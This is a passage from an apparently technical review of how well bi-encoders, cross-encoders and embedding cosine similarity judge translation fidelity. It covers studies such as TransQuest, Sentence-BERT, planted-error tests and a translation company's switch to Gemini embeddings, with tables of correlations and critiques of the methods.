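However, this evidence is limited. The first set has 26 altered instructions and 5 faithful ones, and the second has 30 and 10. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.533 runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the cross-encoder could be anything from worse than guessing to moderately useful. It was also trained for a different task in one language, so we can infer little from its failure about COMETKiwi, which was trained on rated translations.

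The whole audit has similar limits. Frias is its only author and labelled all the pairs alone. Each cell of the design has 10 pairs per task, and most of the confidence intervals include chance level. One language model generated the texts, which are short English instructions about software and clinical work. These limits have little effect on the main finding about naive tests, because it follows from how people write reversals and paraphrases. The exact figures for individual encoders could easily change with a larger set.

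### Errors that joint readers also miss

Other metrics that read the source and the translation together also have weak points. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) took English translations that GPT-4o-mini had made from Classical Chinese texts and produced 1,031 copies with one error each and 334 copies with a harmless change, such as a different way of writing a Chinese name. Specialists in Classical Chinese had chosen the eight error types after reviewing machine translations of 150 difficult passages. One error changes a duke to a king, and another changes "I am not known" to "I was not known".

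The metrics included COMET, which encodes each text separately, and three that process the texts together: XCOMET, Google's MetricX-24, and GEMBA, which uses a GPT model to rate the translation. Quinjica and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics reliably detects wrong tenses or titles, and that MetricX-24 does best overall.

For each metric, Quinjica and colleagues calculated how much every change lowered the score, then standardised the results. Standardising normally subtracts the metric's average drop, so a value of 0 means an average drop rather than no drop. If three errors lower a score by 10, 3 and 2 points, the average drop is 5, and the two smaller drops become negative even though the metric scored all three corrupted versions lower. Quinjica and colleagues interpret negative values as cases where the metric scored the corrupted version higher, but a negative value does not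 establish this.

This also makes it hard to compare metrics. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, has negative values for seven of the eight error types, probably because one type, output in Chinese instead of English, greatly lowered its score. MetricX-24 gave unusually high scores to output in the wrong language, which lowers its average drop and so raises its values for every other error type.

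Comparing an error with a harmless change under the same metric avoids the problem. The version of MetricX-24 that uses only the source and the translation has a value of −0.12 for both wrong tenses and wrong titles, −0.17 for a harmless change in how a name is written, and +1.06 for wrong pronouns. Its score therefore drops sharply when "he" becomes "I", but hardly more for a wrong title than for a missing space in a name. The corresponding version of XCOMET has values of −0.09 for wrong titles and −0.11 for harmless changes to sentence boundaries.

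Tense was also one of COMETKiwi's weakest categories in Greek, at 82.67 percent. The two results are not quite equivalent, because Classical Chinese does not mark tense and readers infer it from context. A Classical Chinese source may therefore contain nothing that contradicts a wrong tense in the English translation.

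## Comparisons that build both designs on the same base model

COMETKiwi's lead over the bi-encoders in the English–Greek test could come from processing the two texts together or from training on rated translations, and the test cannot separate these effects. Most comparisons between plain cosine scores and trained evaluators have the same problem.

A fairer experiment builds both designs from one pre-trained model and trains them on the same examples, so that the main remaining difference is whether the model reads the texts together. Even then, the two designs usually train with different loss functions (the quantity that training minimises). A cross-encoder often outputs a probability p that the two texts match, and trains with cross-entropy:

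correct pair: −ln p
wrong pair: −ln(1 − p)

A bi-encoder outputs a cosine, and often trains with a contrastive loss. In one common form, with d = 1 − cosine and a fixed margin m, this is

correct pair: d²
wrong pair: max(0, m − d)²

If the margin m is 0.5, a wrong pair adds nothing to the contrastive loss once its cosine is 0.5 or lower, so training stops lowering it. The cross-entropy loss for a wrong pair is still 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.1, so training keeps lowering p towards 0. The two designs can therefore spread their scores very differently even when they tell good pairs from bad ones equally well, and a fixed cutoff will affect them differently.

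### BERT against Sentence-BERT

Reimers and Gurevych used BERT, Google's 2018 language model, in both ways on the STS Benchmark of rated English sentence pairs. These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings for the smaller version of BERT, multiplied by 100:

| Design | Training after general pre-training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of token vectors, cosine | none | 46.35 |
| Bi-encoder | entailment labels | 77.03 |
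| Bi-encoder | similarity ratings | 84.67 |
| Cross-encoder | similarity ratings | 84.30 |
| Bi-encoder | entailment labels, then ratings | 85.35 |
| Cross-encoder | entailment labels, then ratings | 88.33 |

Training raised the correlation of the bi-encoder's cosine score by 39 points, and the cross-encoder, which reads the sentences together, scored 3 points higher still. When trained on the ratings alone, the two designs scored about the same. Adding the entailment labels raised the cross-encoder by 4 points and the bi-encoder by less than 1. The cross-encoder may have gained more because entailment data includes contradictions, which often share many words with the sentence they contradict, and it may be better able to learn from such pairs. Results were similar with the larger version of BERT, where the cross-encoder reached 88.77 and the bi-encoder 86.10 after both kinds of training.

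The gap was wider on unfamiliar topics. Reimers and Gurevych also trained both designs to rate the similarity of two arguments about gun control, gay marriage or the death penalty. When the training and test arguments covered the same topics, the correlations were 74.84 for the cross-encoder and 74.13 for the bi-encoder. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, the correlations fell to 57.23 and 50.65. They explain that a cross-encoder can compare the two arguments word by word, while a bi-encoder has to map arguments on a topic it has never seen to suitable places in its vector space.

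*Augmented SBERT* (2020) also found that bi-encoders lose much more performance than cross-encoders when the domain changes. It proposed labelling additional sentence pairs with a cross-encoder and training the bi-encoder on them, which improved the bi-encoder by 1 to 6 percentage points. The choice of pairs to label mattered a great deal. So part of the gap between the designs comes from the bi-encoder's need for more labelled data, some of which a cross-encoder can supply.

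### Comparisons that also changed the base model

Two other early comparisons favoured the cross-encoder, but they changed the base model as well as the design.

Yang, Hernandez Abrego and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Multilingual Sentence Embedding using Bi-directional Dual Encoder with Additive Margin Softmax*, searched two collections of text in different languages for sentences that translate each other. They used a bi-encoder to find each sentence's nearest neighbour and kept the pairs whose raw cosine similarity was above a cutoff. For French, German, Russian and Chinese, each paired with English, the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 86 and 89 on the same training data they had used to choose the cutoff.

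They then tried two ways to improve the scores. The first kept the bi-encoder but compared each pair's cosine with the average cosine between the two sentences and their nearest neighbours. The new score is φ/a + φ, where φ is the pair's cosine and a is that average. A pair with φ = 0.80 and a = 0.78 scores 1.83, while a pair with φ = 0.75 and a = 0.60 scores 2.00. This method raised F1 to between 89 and 93 on the test data. The second passed the candidates to a multilingual BERT cross-encoder, which reached an F1 of 93.4 to 97.2.

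Yang and colleagues trained the cross-encoder on this task's own labels, with ten wrong pairs for each correct one. The wrong pairs were nearest neighbours, so they resembled the near-misses the model would have to reject. The bi-encoder was a smaller network trained on other translation data. The gain therefore combines the effects of joint reading, a different model and better-suited training examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cross-encoder probably also learned which partial translations the dataset counts as correct, which has little to do with comparing words.

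Their list of errors includes an English sentence giving median incomes of 26,397 for men and 25,521 for women, paired with a Chinese sentence giving 52,454 and 43,750. The pair had a cosine of 0.89, so it passed the cutoff of 0.78. The cutoff rejected two correct but loose translations, which scored 0.74 and 0.69. The bi-encoders in the Greek test got nearly all the number items right, but that test did not use a cutoff.

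Risch and colleagues compared the two designs on a related task, deciding whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. People had labelled pairs of answers as different, partly similar or equivalent. For example, "UV" and "ultraviolet" are equivalent, and "Priestley" is partly similar to "Joseph Priestley". The cross-encoder, which they call Semantic Answer Similarity, had a higher Pearson correlation with the labels than the bi-encoder on every dataset.

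Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, repeated the evaluation with Spearman correlation, after removing duplicates and correcting some labels. They argue that Pearson's assumptions do not hold for this data. The table separates pairs of answers with no words in common from pairs that share some:

| Answer pairs | Pearson, bi-encoder | Pearson, cross-encoder | Spearman, bi-encoder | Spearman, cross-encoder |
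|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (English), no shared words | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD (English), some shared words | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| NQ-open (English), no shared words | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| NQ-open (English), some shared words | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| GermanQuAD, no shared words | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GermanQuAD, some shared words | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

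The cross-encoder keeps its lead except on English answers without shared words. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus conclude that bi-encoders did better on these answers, but the differences are only 0.01. The cross-encoder's scores cluster near 0, so a few high scores on true matches can probably raise its Pearson correlation even if the many low scores are poorly ordered.

Neither evaluation can isolate the effect of reading both texts together. The English cross-encoder is a 24-layer RoBERTa model, while the bi-encoder is a 12-layer XLM-RoBERTa model. Their training data also differed, although both sets included the STS Benchmark.

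The re-evaluation did find that the cross-encoder's score can depend heavily on input order. It scored "11" and "eleven" at 0.09 in that order and 0.89 in reverse. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions when one encoder processes both texts. A translation checker can always put the source first, but a model whose score changes this much with order has not reliably learned that the two numbers are equal.

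### The same model, ratings and loss

The closest comparison on translations between human languages comes from *TransQuest* (Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov, 2020), which builds both designs from XLM-R-large, a model that covers 104 languages. *TransQuest* trains both on the same 7,000 rated translations per language pair, with the same settings and the same loss (the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating).

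These are the Pearson correlations with professional translators' ratings, on 1,000 test translations per language pair:

| Language pair | Bi-encoder | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nepali–English | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Estonian–English | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Russian–English | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| English–Chinese | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| English–German | 0.40 | 0.47 |

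The cross-encoder led by 0.05 to 0.09 on every pair. Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained both designs to predict how much editing a translation would need. The cross-encoder led on all eight datasets, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. Because both designs use the same loss, these 15 results are better evidence for the benefit of reading both sentences together than a comparison between COMETKiwi and an ordinary bi-encoder. A small difference remains, because the cross-encoder's output layer can adjust the scores to fit the ratings and a cosine cannot.

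Training matters more than joint reading here too. Sun and Wang used an encoder with no training on translation ratings and found a correlation of about 0.15 between cosine similarity and standardised ratings for English–Chinese and English–German translations. The trained bi-encoder in *TransQuest* reached about 0.40 on these language pairs, and joint reading added about 0.07. The comparison is only rough because the encoders and test translations differ.

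Reading the source and translation together helped very little without enough training data. With only 100 rated Nepali translations, the cross-encoder's correlation was 0.12. When Ranasinghe and colleagues trained it first on Estonian, Romanian and Russian and then on the same 100 translations, its correlation was 0.74, close to the 0.79 it reached with 7,000 Nepali translations.

The base model also mattered more than the design. Ranasinghe and colleagues built a cross-encoder from multilingual BERT, an older and smaller model, and it did worse than the XLM-R bi-encoder in all 14 comparisons that included both. Comparing only these two models would wrongly suggest that encoding the texts separately is better.

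On the same graphics processor, the cross-encoder took 35 seconds to score 1,000 translations and the bi-encoder took 16. This is close to the twofold difference expected from the amount of attention computation, and smaller than the fivefold difference implied by the speeds in the Sentence-BERT experiments. Ranasinghe and colleagues recommend the cross-encoder when accuracy matters more and the bi-encoder when speed matters more.

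### Planted errors in the same translations

Higher correlation with ratings does not guarantee that a model detects changes of meaning. In *Pushing the Right Buttons*, Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) tested both *TransQuest* designs on altered copies of translations into English that professionals had rated highly. Some copies had changes that should preserve the meaning, such as different punctuation, articles or capital letters. Others had changes that should alter it, such as a deleted negation, a missing or random word, or an antonym.

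| Source language | Design | Original | Harmless change | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Cross-encoder | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Russian | Bi-encoder | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Estonian | Cross-encoder | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Estonian | Bi-encoder | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Nepali | Cross-encoder | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Nepali | Bi-encoder | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The table shows average scores. The cross-encoder's score fell clearly when the meaning changed, while the bi-encoder's barely changed for Russian and Estonian, even though it had trained on the same ratings. The table omits Romanian and Sinhala because the bi-encoder's published figures for the two languages are identical in all three columns, which looks like a copying error. The Nepali figures are based on only 100 translations.

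The cross-encoder also makes errors that the averages don't show. One Russian source says that a man named Blackwood had not intended to offend Buddhism. The cross-encoder gave the correct translation 0.83 and a copy with the "not" removed 0.82. In another translation, swapping punctuation marks at random lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.69. Kanojia and colleagues found that, overall, deleting a negation or substituting antonyms lowered the scores about as little as harmless changes did. They point out that missing negations are serious but rare in the data, so a model can overlook them and its scores can still correlate well with human ratings.

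A contrastive test would count the Blackwood example as a success, because the false translation scored 0.82 and the correct one 0.83. This may partly explain why COMETKiwi, a different cross-encoder, did so well on negation in the Greek test. A cutoff more than 0.01 below the correct translation's score would accept the false one too.

The cross-encoder also gave 0.83 to the untranslated Russian sentence. Kanojia and colleagues suggest that a multilingual model treats two copies of a sentence as equivalent unless its training data includes untranslated output as a type of failure. Reading the two texts together does not by itself make the model penalize a second text that isn't in English.

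### Translations of database queries

Schwabe and colleagues built their two checkers from ModernBERT, a more recent English encoder. They trained the bi-encoder with a contrastive loss and the cross-encoder with cross-entropy, using the same synthetic examples for both. For each of the roughly 6,000 SPARQL queries in the training set, GPT-4o wrote an English question to serve as the correct translation and a wrong one with similar wording but a clearly different meaning.

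For the test, Schwabe and colleagues took 300 queries from LC-QuAD 2.0, a public collection of questions and queries. Four language models translated each query, and the collection already contained a version written by people. They checked all of these translations by hand, and then counted a checker's score above 0.5 as a verdict of "correct":

| Translations by | Share correct | Accuracy, bi-encoder | Accuracy, cross-encoder | Precision, bi-encoder | Precision, cross-encoder | Recall, bi-encoder | Recall, cross-encoder |
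|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 7B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| o1-mini | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| People | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

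The cross-encoder had higher average precision (0.92 against 0.86) and slightly lower average recall (0.85 against 0.88). A checker that accepts every translation would have an accuracy equal to the "share correct" column, which averages 0.80. On average, neither design improves much on that. For o1-mini and GPT-4o, so few translations were wrong that accepting all of them would have been more accurate than using either checker.

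The two designs differed most on translations by Llama 3 7B, a small open model. About 117 of its 300 translations were wrong. The published precision and recall imply that the bi-encoder accepted about 53 of these and the cross-encoder about 14, while each accepted about 143 of the 183 good ones.

On the translations written by people, the bi-encoder was more accurate, at 0.72 against 0.66. The cross-encoder accepted fewer of the 120 wrong translations, about 26 against 48, but it rejected about 76 of the 180 good ones, compared with 36 for the bi-encoder. Both checkers had learned from GPT-4o's phrasing, and people phrase questions differently. The cross-encoder seems to have learned that phrasing more narrowly, the opposite of what Reimers and Gurevych found for unfamiliar topics. The difference in accuracy is about 18 of the 300 translations, so another sample could shrink it considerably.

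For example, the cross-encoder mistakenly gave a score of 0.04 to a correct translation that asked for the opposite of "the characteristic embodiment of the mathematical descriptions of Earth's complex shape". The score was apparently low because the translation used this description of the subject instead of the short name in the query, "figure of the Earth". Schwabe and colleagues suggest giving the checkers the descriptions as well.

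Schwabe and colleagues also used the checkers to clean the data, discarding every translation that scored below 0.6:

| Translations by | Correct before | Correct after, bi-encoder | Kept, bi-encoder | Correct after, cross-encoder | Kept, cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 7B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 57% | 0.91 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.91 | 90% | 0.93 | 91% |
| o1-mini | 0.94 | 0.95 | 92% | 0.97 | 92% |
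| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.98 | 93% | 0.98 | 93% |
| People | 0.60 | 0.78 | 58% | 0.81 | 43% |

With Llama's output, the cross-encoder kept fewer translations than the bi-encoder but more good ones, about 142 to 123. With the versions written by people, it kept about 104 good ones and the bi-encoder about 136. A company that can cheaply produce more translations might accept losing good ones for slightly cleaner data, but one with a fixed set of texts to deliver would have to pay people to review the good translations the cross-encoder rejected.

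The cross-encoder's scores cluster near 0 and 1 and the bi-encoder's are more spread out, as expected from their loss functions. Schwabe and colleagues argue that this makes the bi-encoder easier to tune, since moving the cutoff changes its verdicts more. The Llama results give little support for that. Raising the bi-encoder's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 removed about 25 more translations, most of them correct, without improving precision. A higher cutoff might work better, but they did not report results for one.

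The cross-encoder's average score also has a reported rank correlation of 1.00 with human accuracy, but this is based on averages for only four language models. A random ordering of four models would match the human ranking one time in 24. The average scores for Gemini and o1-mini also both round to 0.91. If they were exactly tied, the correlation would be 0.95, the same as that of BLEU, an old metric that counts matching word sequences, on the same four models. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the cross-encoder can judge a single translation.

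### Does a larger bi-encoder catch up?

A bi-encoder built from a larger model might make up for reading the texts separately. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) tested this on entity matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. It built both designs from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model:

| Parameters | F1, bi-encoder | F1, cross-encoder | Gap |
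|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 72.5 | 83.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 billion | 79.0 | 84.1 | 5.1 |
| 8 billion | 81.5 | 84.1 | 2.6 |

The gap narrowed as the models grew, but the smallest cross-encoder still beat the largest bi-encoder. For a checker that scores each pair once, a cross-encoder of 0.6 billion parameters would need less compute than a bi-encoder of 8 billion. In an older pair of systems built on RoBERTa, the cross-encoder also did better on average. Matching records often depends on comparing individual details such as a model number, so it is more like checking names and figures in a translation than checking tense or negation.

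### A case where neither design wins

Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, found no consistent advantage for either design. They had the answers of 502 German-speaking people to two personality questionnaires, and asked whether statements with similar wording also receive similar answers. For each combination of a trait from one questionnaire and a domain from the other, they used the models' similarity scores to predict how strongly the answers correlate. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the scores explain, for German and English versions of the statements:

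| Base model | Bi-encoder, German | Cross-encoder, German | Bi-encoder, English | Cross-encoder, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.277 | 0.004 | 0.490 | 0.009 |
| ModernBERT | 0.028 | 0.270 | 0.414 | 0.276 |
| RoBERTa | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.123 | 0.285 |

The bi-encoder was clearly ahead in three of the six comparisons and the cross-encoder in two. The RoBERTa models were about level on the German statements.

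Kainz and colleagues used existing models without further training, so models with the same base had often learned different tasks. The MiniLM cross-encoder that explained almost none of the variation had learned to rank English search results, while the ModernBERT and RoBERTa cross-encoders had learned to predict similarity ratings. Two other MiniLM cross-encoders, trained to rank search results in both English and German, explained about 31% of the variation on the German statements. The study therefore controls for the base model but not for the training, and Kainz and colleagues conclude that training matters more than the design.

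Their outcome is also far from translation fidelity. Answers can correlate because two traits tend to occur in the same people, even if the statements mean different things. The analysis also ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative. People who agree with "I worry a lot" will mostly disagree with "I never worry", which produces a strong negative correlation. A model therefore does better in this analysis if it gives the two statements a high similarity score, whereas a translation checker should give them a low one.

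Kainz and colleagues suggest that cross-encoders help mainly when a short query is compared with a long passage, and that questionnaire statements are too short and too alike in form to benefit. The *TransQuest* results do not fit this explanation well, because a source and its translation are also similar in length and form, yet the cross-encoder outperformed the bi-encoder on every language pair.

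### Training one vector to notice near-misses

Ralev and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that one vector per sentence cannot serve every purpose, tested the effect of training directly on near-misses, which were sentences with an added or moved negation, swapped roles or attributes, or a reversed spatial relation. They fine-tuned four English bi-encoders on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers. They then trained a second version of each encoder on a mixture with 19 percent near-misses.

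They measured search quality on a set of unrelated search tasks with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for right documents in the top ten results, and more credit for higher places:

| Encoder | Without near-misses | With near-misses | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | 8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | 9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | 8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | 40.3% |

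The near-miss training considerably lowered the cosines of negated and spatially reversed sentences. It helped less with swapped roles and attributes, which the encoders still did not clearly separate from other pairs. The training also reduced the encoders' search quality.

How the near-misses were used in training may have made the loss worse. In each near-miss example, the sentence that should score high was an exact copy of the original. An exact copy has a cosine of 1 with the original whatever the encoder learns, apart from random noise during training. These examples therefore pushed edited sentences away without pulling paraphrases closer. Training was also short, usually about four minutes per configuration. The 40 percent drop comes from the one medium-sized encoder and may not be typical.

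A drop in search quality matters little to a company that only compares each source with its own translation. It could use one encoder for search and train another to check translations. But near-miss training without paraphrases could also push free but faithful translations away from their sources, and Ralev and colleagues did not test that.

They also compared ways of using the token vectors instead of the pooled vector. All of the methods start from the table of token-by-token cosines. For MaxSim, Ralev and colleagues average the best matches instead of adding them up. Suppose the encoder gives these cosines for "dog bit man" and "man bit dog":

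| | man | bit | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| **bit** | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| **man** | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

For the reversed sentence "man bit dog", MaxSim gives (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 3, or 0.92. For the paraphrase "hound bit guy", the cosines are 0.70 for "dog" and "hound", 0.95 for "bit", and 0.70 for "man" and "guy", so MaxSim gives 0.78. The reversed sentence scores higher, although its high cosines run from the top right of the similarity matrix to the bottom left, while the paraphrase's run from the top left to the bottom right.

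Ralev and colleagues also tried two small networks that take the whole table as input, one that detects local patterns and a transformer. They trained each either on top of a frozen encoder or jointly with the encoder. On 5,964 near-misses held out from training, MaxSim and two other simple formulas gave scores close to those for identical sentences, while both networks scored much lower. The transformer trained jointly with the encoder did best on reversed spatial relations. In Kang and colleagues' image experiments, a small transformer given similar tables hardly beat guessing, so this method's success depends on the training.

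With the encoder frozen, MaxSim was the best of the methods at reordering the top 100 results in ordinary search. A company that chose its scoring rule by search quality could therefore end up with one that accepts reversed sentences.

The near-miss test contains only pairs that should score low, so a network that gave every pair a low score would pass it. The search results suggest that the networks did not do this, but those results do not show how the networks score close paraphrases, which a translation checker has to accept.

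All of these experiments use English on both sides, where crossed matches usually signal a change of meaning. Matches between languages often cross even when the meaning is the same. For example, "Den Mann biss der Hund" is a correct German version of "The dog bit the man", but its table has the same crossed pattern as the reversed English sentence. A network for checking translations would have to be trained on pairs in the relevant languages to learn when a crossed pattern is an error.

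## A translation company that replaced its trained scorer with cosine similarity

Welocalize, which translates for large businesses, used a quality estimation model from the COMET family to decide which machine translations needed a human reviewer. It replaced that model in production with the cosine similarity between embeddings from Google's Gemini. Zaikis and colleagues at Welocalize then tested the new scorer on the company's own translations and presented the results at a machine translation conference in June 2026.

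Welocalize made the switch because general-purpose embeddings support many languages, reduce the number of systems to maintain, and may already be in use elsewhere in a company, according to its paper *Why Semantic Similarity Isn’t Enough for Translation Quality Estimation*. The new scorer embeds the source and the translation separately, computes the cosine similarity, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Translations that score at or above a threshold skip human review, and the rest go to a professional linguist. The threshold can differ between clients.

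The test data were 10,000 segments from six accounts, covering 38 target languages. A person had judged whether each translation was fit to publish, and 41.1 percent were, so approving everything would be wrong more than half the time.

### Saturation

Most scores fell between 0.94 and 0.99, for good and bad translations alike. The acceptable segments averaged 0.951 and the others 0.947. Zaikis and colleagues call this saturation, and explain that even a poor translation keeps most of the meaning of its source, as when a translated printer manual gets three terms wrong but still describes the same printer.

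The AUC of the cosine was 0.627, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. To see what this means for a cutoff, suppose that both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. The formula from the section on planted errors, AUC = Φ(m / (σ√2)), then gives σ ≈ 0.0087 for a gap m of 0.004. With 4,110 acceptable and 5,890 unacceptable segments, different cutoffs would have roughly these results:

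| Cutoff | Acceptable segments approved | Unacceptable segments approved | Share of approved segments that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.940 | 3,690 | 4,650 | 44% |
| 0.949 | 2,430 | 2,410 | 50% |
| 0.960 | 620 | 400 | 61% |
| 0.970 | 60 | 25 | 71% |

With the cutoff at the midpoint between the two averages, half of the approved translations would be unfit to publish. With a cutoff of 0.970, the approved translations are better, but fewer than 1 in 100 segments pass, so the company would save almost no review work. The real scores are probably not this symmetrical, because both averages lie near the bottom of the 0.94–0.99 range. The figures for high cutoffs are the least certain.

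The problem is that the gap between the two averages is less than half of a standard deviation. A narrow range alone doesn't prevent good ranking, since E5 encoders have a similar one and still rank English sentence pairs well.

### Attempts to repair the score

Zaikis and colleagues first looked for a fault in the vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, had shown that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the cosine in language models. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, an older language model, one of the 768 dimensions supplied more than 99 percent of the average cosine between random tokens.

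Timkey and van Schijndel then removed the largest contributors and compared the new cosines with the old ones using r², the square of the Pearson correlation. An r² of 1 means a straight line predicts the old cosines exactly from the new ones. After they removed one position, r² was 0.028 in XLNet's last layer and 0.046 in BERT's second-to-last layer, so nearly all the variation in the old cosines had come from one number in each vector.

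Gemini's embeddings also have large dimensions, and five of them supplied nearly a quarter of the total similarity. But when Zaikis and colleagues removed them, r² was 0.9991, and the accept-or-review decisions hardly changed. Timkey and van Schijndel had described this harmless case, in which a dimension has a large value that is almost the same for every text, so it adds nearly the same amount to every cosine. Suppose the five dimensions add 0.23 to every score. Removing them lowers 0.951 to 0.721 and 0.947 to 0.717, and recomputing the vectors' lengths rescales both scores without changing their order.

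r² measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, not how well their rankings agree. But at an r² of 0.9991, the standard deviation of the residuals is only about 3 percent of that of the scores. Segments with nearly equal scores may swap ranks, but these changes are far too small to separate two groups that overlap so heavily.

A simpler check, measuring the share of the variance in the single most variable dimension, can indicate in advance whether this kind of repair is worth trying. Across the 19 encoders that Parupudi tested, this share predicted how much other formulas could improve on the cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The check does not detect large but constant dimensions like those in the Gemini vectors. Knowing that an encoder was trained for similarity is not a reliable substitute for the check, because E5-Mistral was trained that way and still had the problem.

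As a second repair, Zaikis and colleagues recalibrated the scores by normalising them and fitting an isotonic regression to the human judgments. The AUC stayed at 0.627 because it depends only on the order of the scores, which recalibration preserved. Fitting a separate function for each target language could have changed the pooled ranking, but 10,000 segments in 38 languages average only about 260 per language, which is not much for fitting and testing a curve.

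Next, they added measures of the distance between the two vectors, and the AUC fell to 0.561. Some distances add nothing to a cosine. For vectors of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

so the ordinary straight-line distance ranks pairs exactly as the cosine does, in reverse. Other distances, such as the sum of the absolute differences, can rank pairs differently, but Parupudi found that they gave no useful gain on encoders whose variance is well spread. An extra input cannot remove information that the cosine already provides. The fall therefore suggests that the combination picked up patterns in the training segments that did not hold in the test segments.

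### A classifier that also looks at the surface of the text

The repair that worked was a LightGBM classifier, to which Zaikis and colleagues gave the normalised cosine and surface features of the text. Its AUC was 0.751 on 3,000 segments not seen in training. LightGBM builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree can apply different rules to different segments, for example a cutoff of 0.94 for short segments and 0.96 for long ones.

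In the normal model used above, if the company wanted 80 percent of approved segments to be acceptable, a scorer with an AUC of 0.627 could approve about 2 of the 10,000 segments, while one with an AUC of 0.751 could approve about 970. In the study itself, the share of words that could skip review in the best account rose from 14.4 to 34.8 percent, and the number of accounts that met the company's bar for automatic approval rose from one to two of the six. Welocalize cautions that review work does not fall in proportion to the gain in AUC, because it also depends on each account's threshold and content.

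Most of the improvement came from the surface features, which makes the result harder to interpret. These features may correct the cosine for text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that cosine similarity depends on text length, and cites work in which the embeddings of longer texts become more similar to one another. A classifier that has length as an input can then treat a cosine of 0.95 differently for a menu label than for a paragraph.

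Another possibility is that the features predict errors without using the source. If each word has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a 5-word segment has no errors 90 percent of the time and a 30-word segment 55 percent of the time. A program that only counted words would then have an AUC well above 0.5. It could help the company decide where to send its reviewers, but it could not detect a dropped "not", because it would give the same score to the correct translation.

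The features may also reveal which client a text belongs to, and approval rates differ between clients. Going by the rates in the study, ranking segments only by their client's approval rate would give an AUC of about 0.60, not far below the cosine's 0.627. Zaikis and colleagues split the data at random, so all six clients appear in both the training and the test segments. If one client's texts have a recognisable length or format, the classifier can learn that client's approval rate. Its AUC for a seventh client could be well below 0.751. Training on five clients and testing on the sixth would have measured how well it does on a new client.

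### The trained model they compared it with

Despite the study's title, *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation*, the company's dedicated quality estimation model did hardly better than the cosine similarity that replaced it. That model, COMET, reached an AUC of 0.631 on the same segments. Going by these figures, the switch barely reduced accuracy.

That COMET model encodes each text separately and scores the vectors with a trained head, so the study does not compare cosine similarity with a model that reads the texts together. Zaikis and colleagues mistakenly think COMETKiwi has the same design, so their conclusion about dedicated models seems to include a cross-encoder that they did not test. Their results do show that, on this data, a head trained on human ratings did no better with separate vectors than cosine similarity did.

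This is surprising because training on ratings helped a bi-encoder a great deal in the *TransQuest* experiments. The kind of text may explain part of the difference. Public metrics learn largely from ratings collected at WMT. Rei and colleagues, for example, pretrained COMETKiwi on 657,000 ratings from WMT's news translation tasks. If the company's model was trained on similar data, it learned what raters dislike in translated news, but clients may reject a product description for other reasons, such as a term that is missing from their glossary.

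A cross-encoder would have the same problem. A translation can be faithful and still unfit to publish because the client calls the product something else, and a scorer given only the source and the translation cannot detect this. COMETKiwi might also have scored near 0.63 if most of the rejected segments were of this kind. If most contained changes of meaning, it should have done better, judging by its lead in the English–Greek test. Testing this on all 10,000 segments would take about six minutes at the speed of the *TransQuest* cross-encoder.

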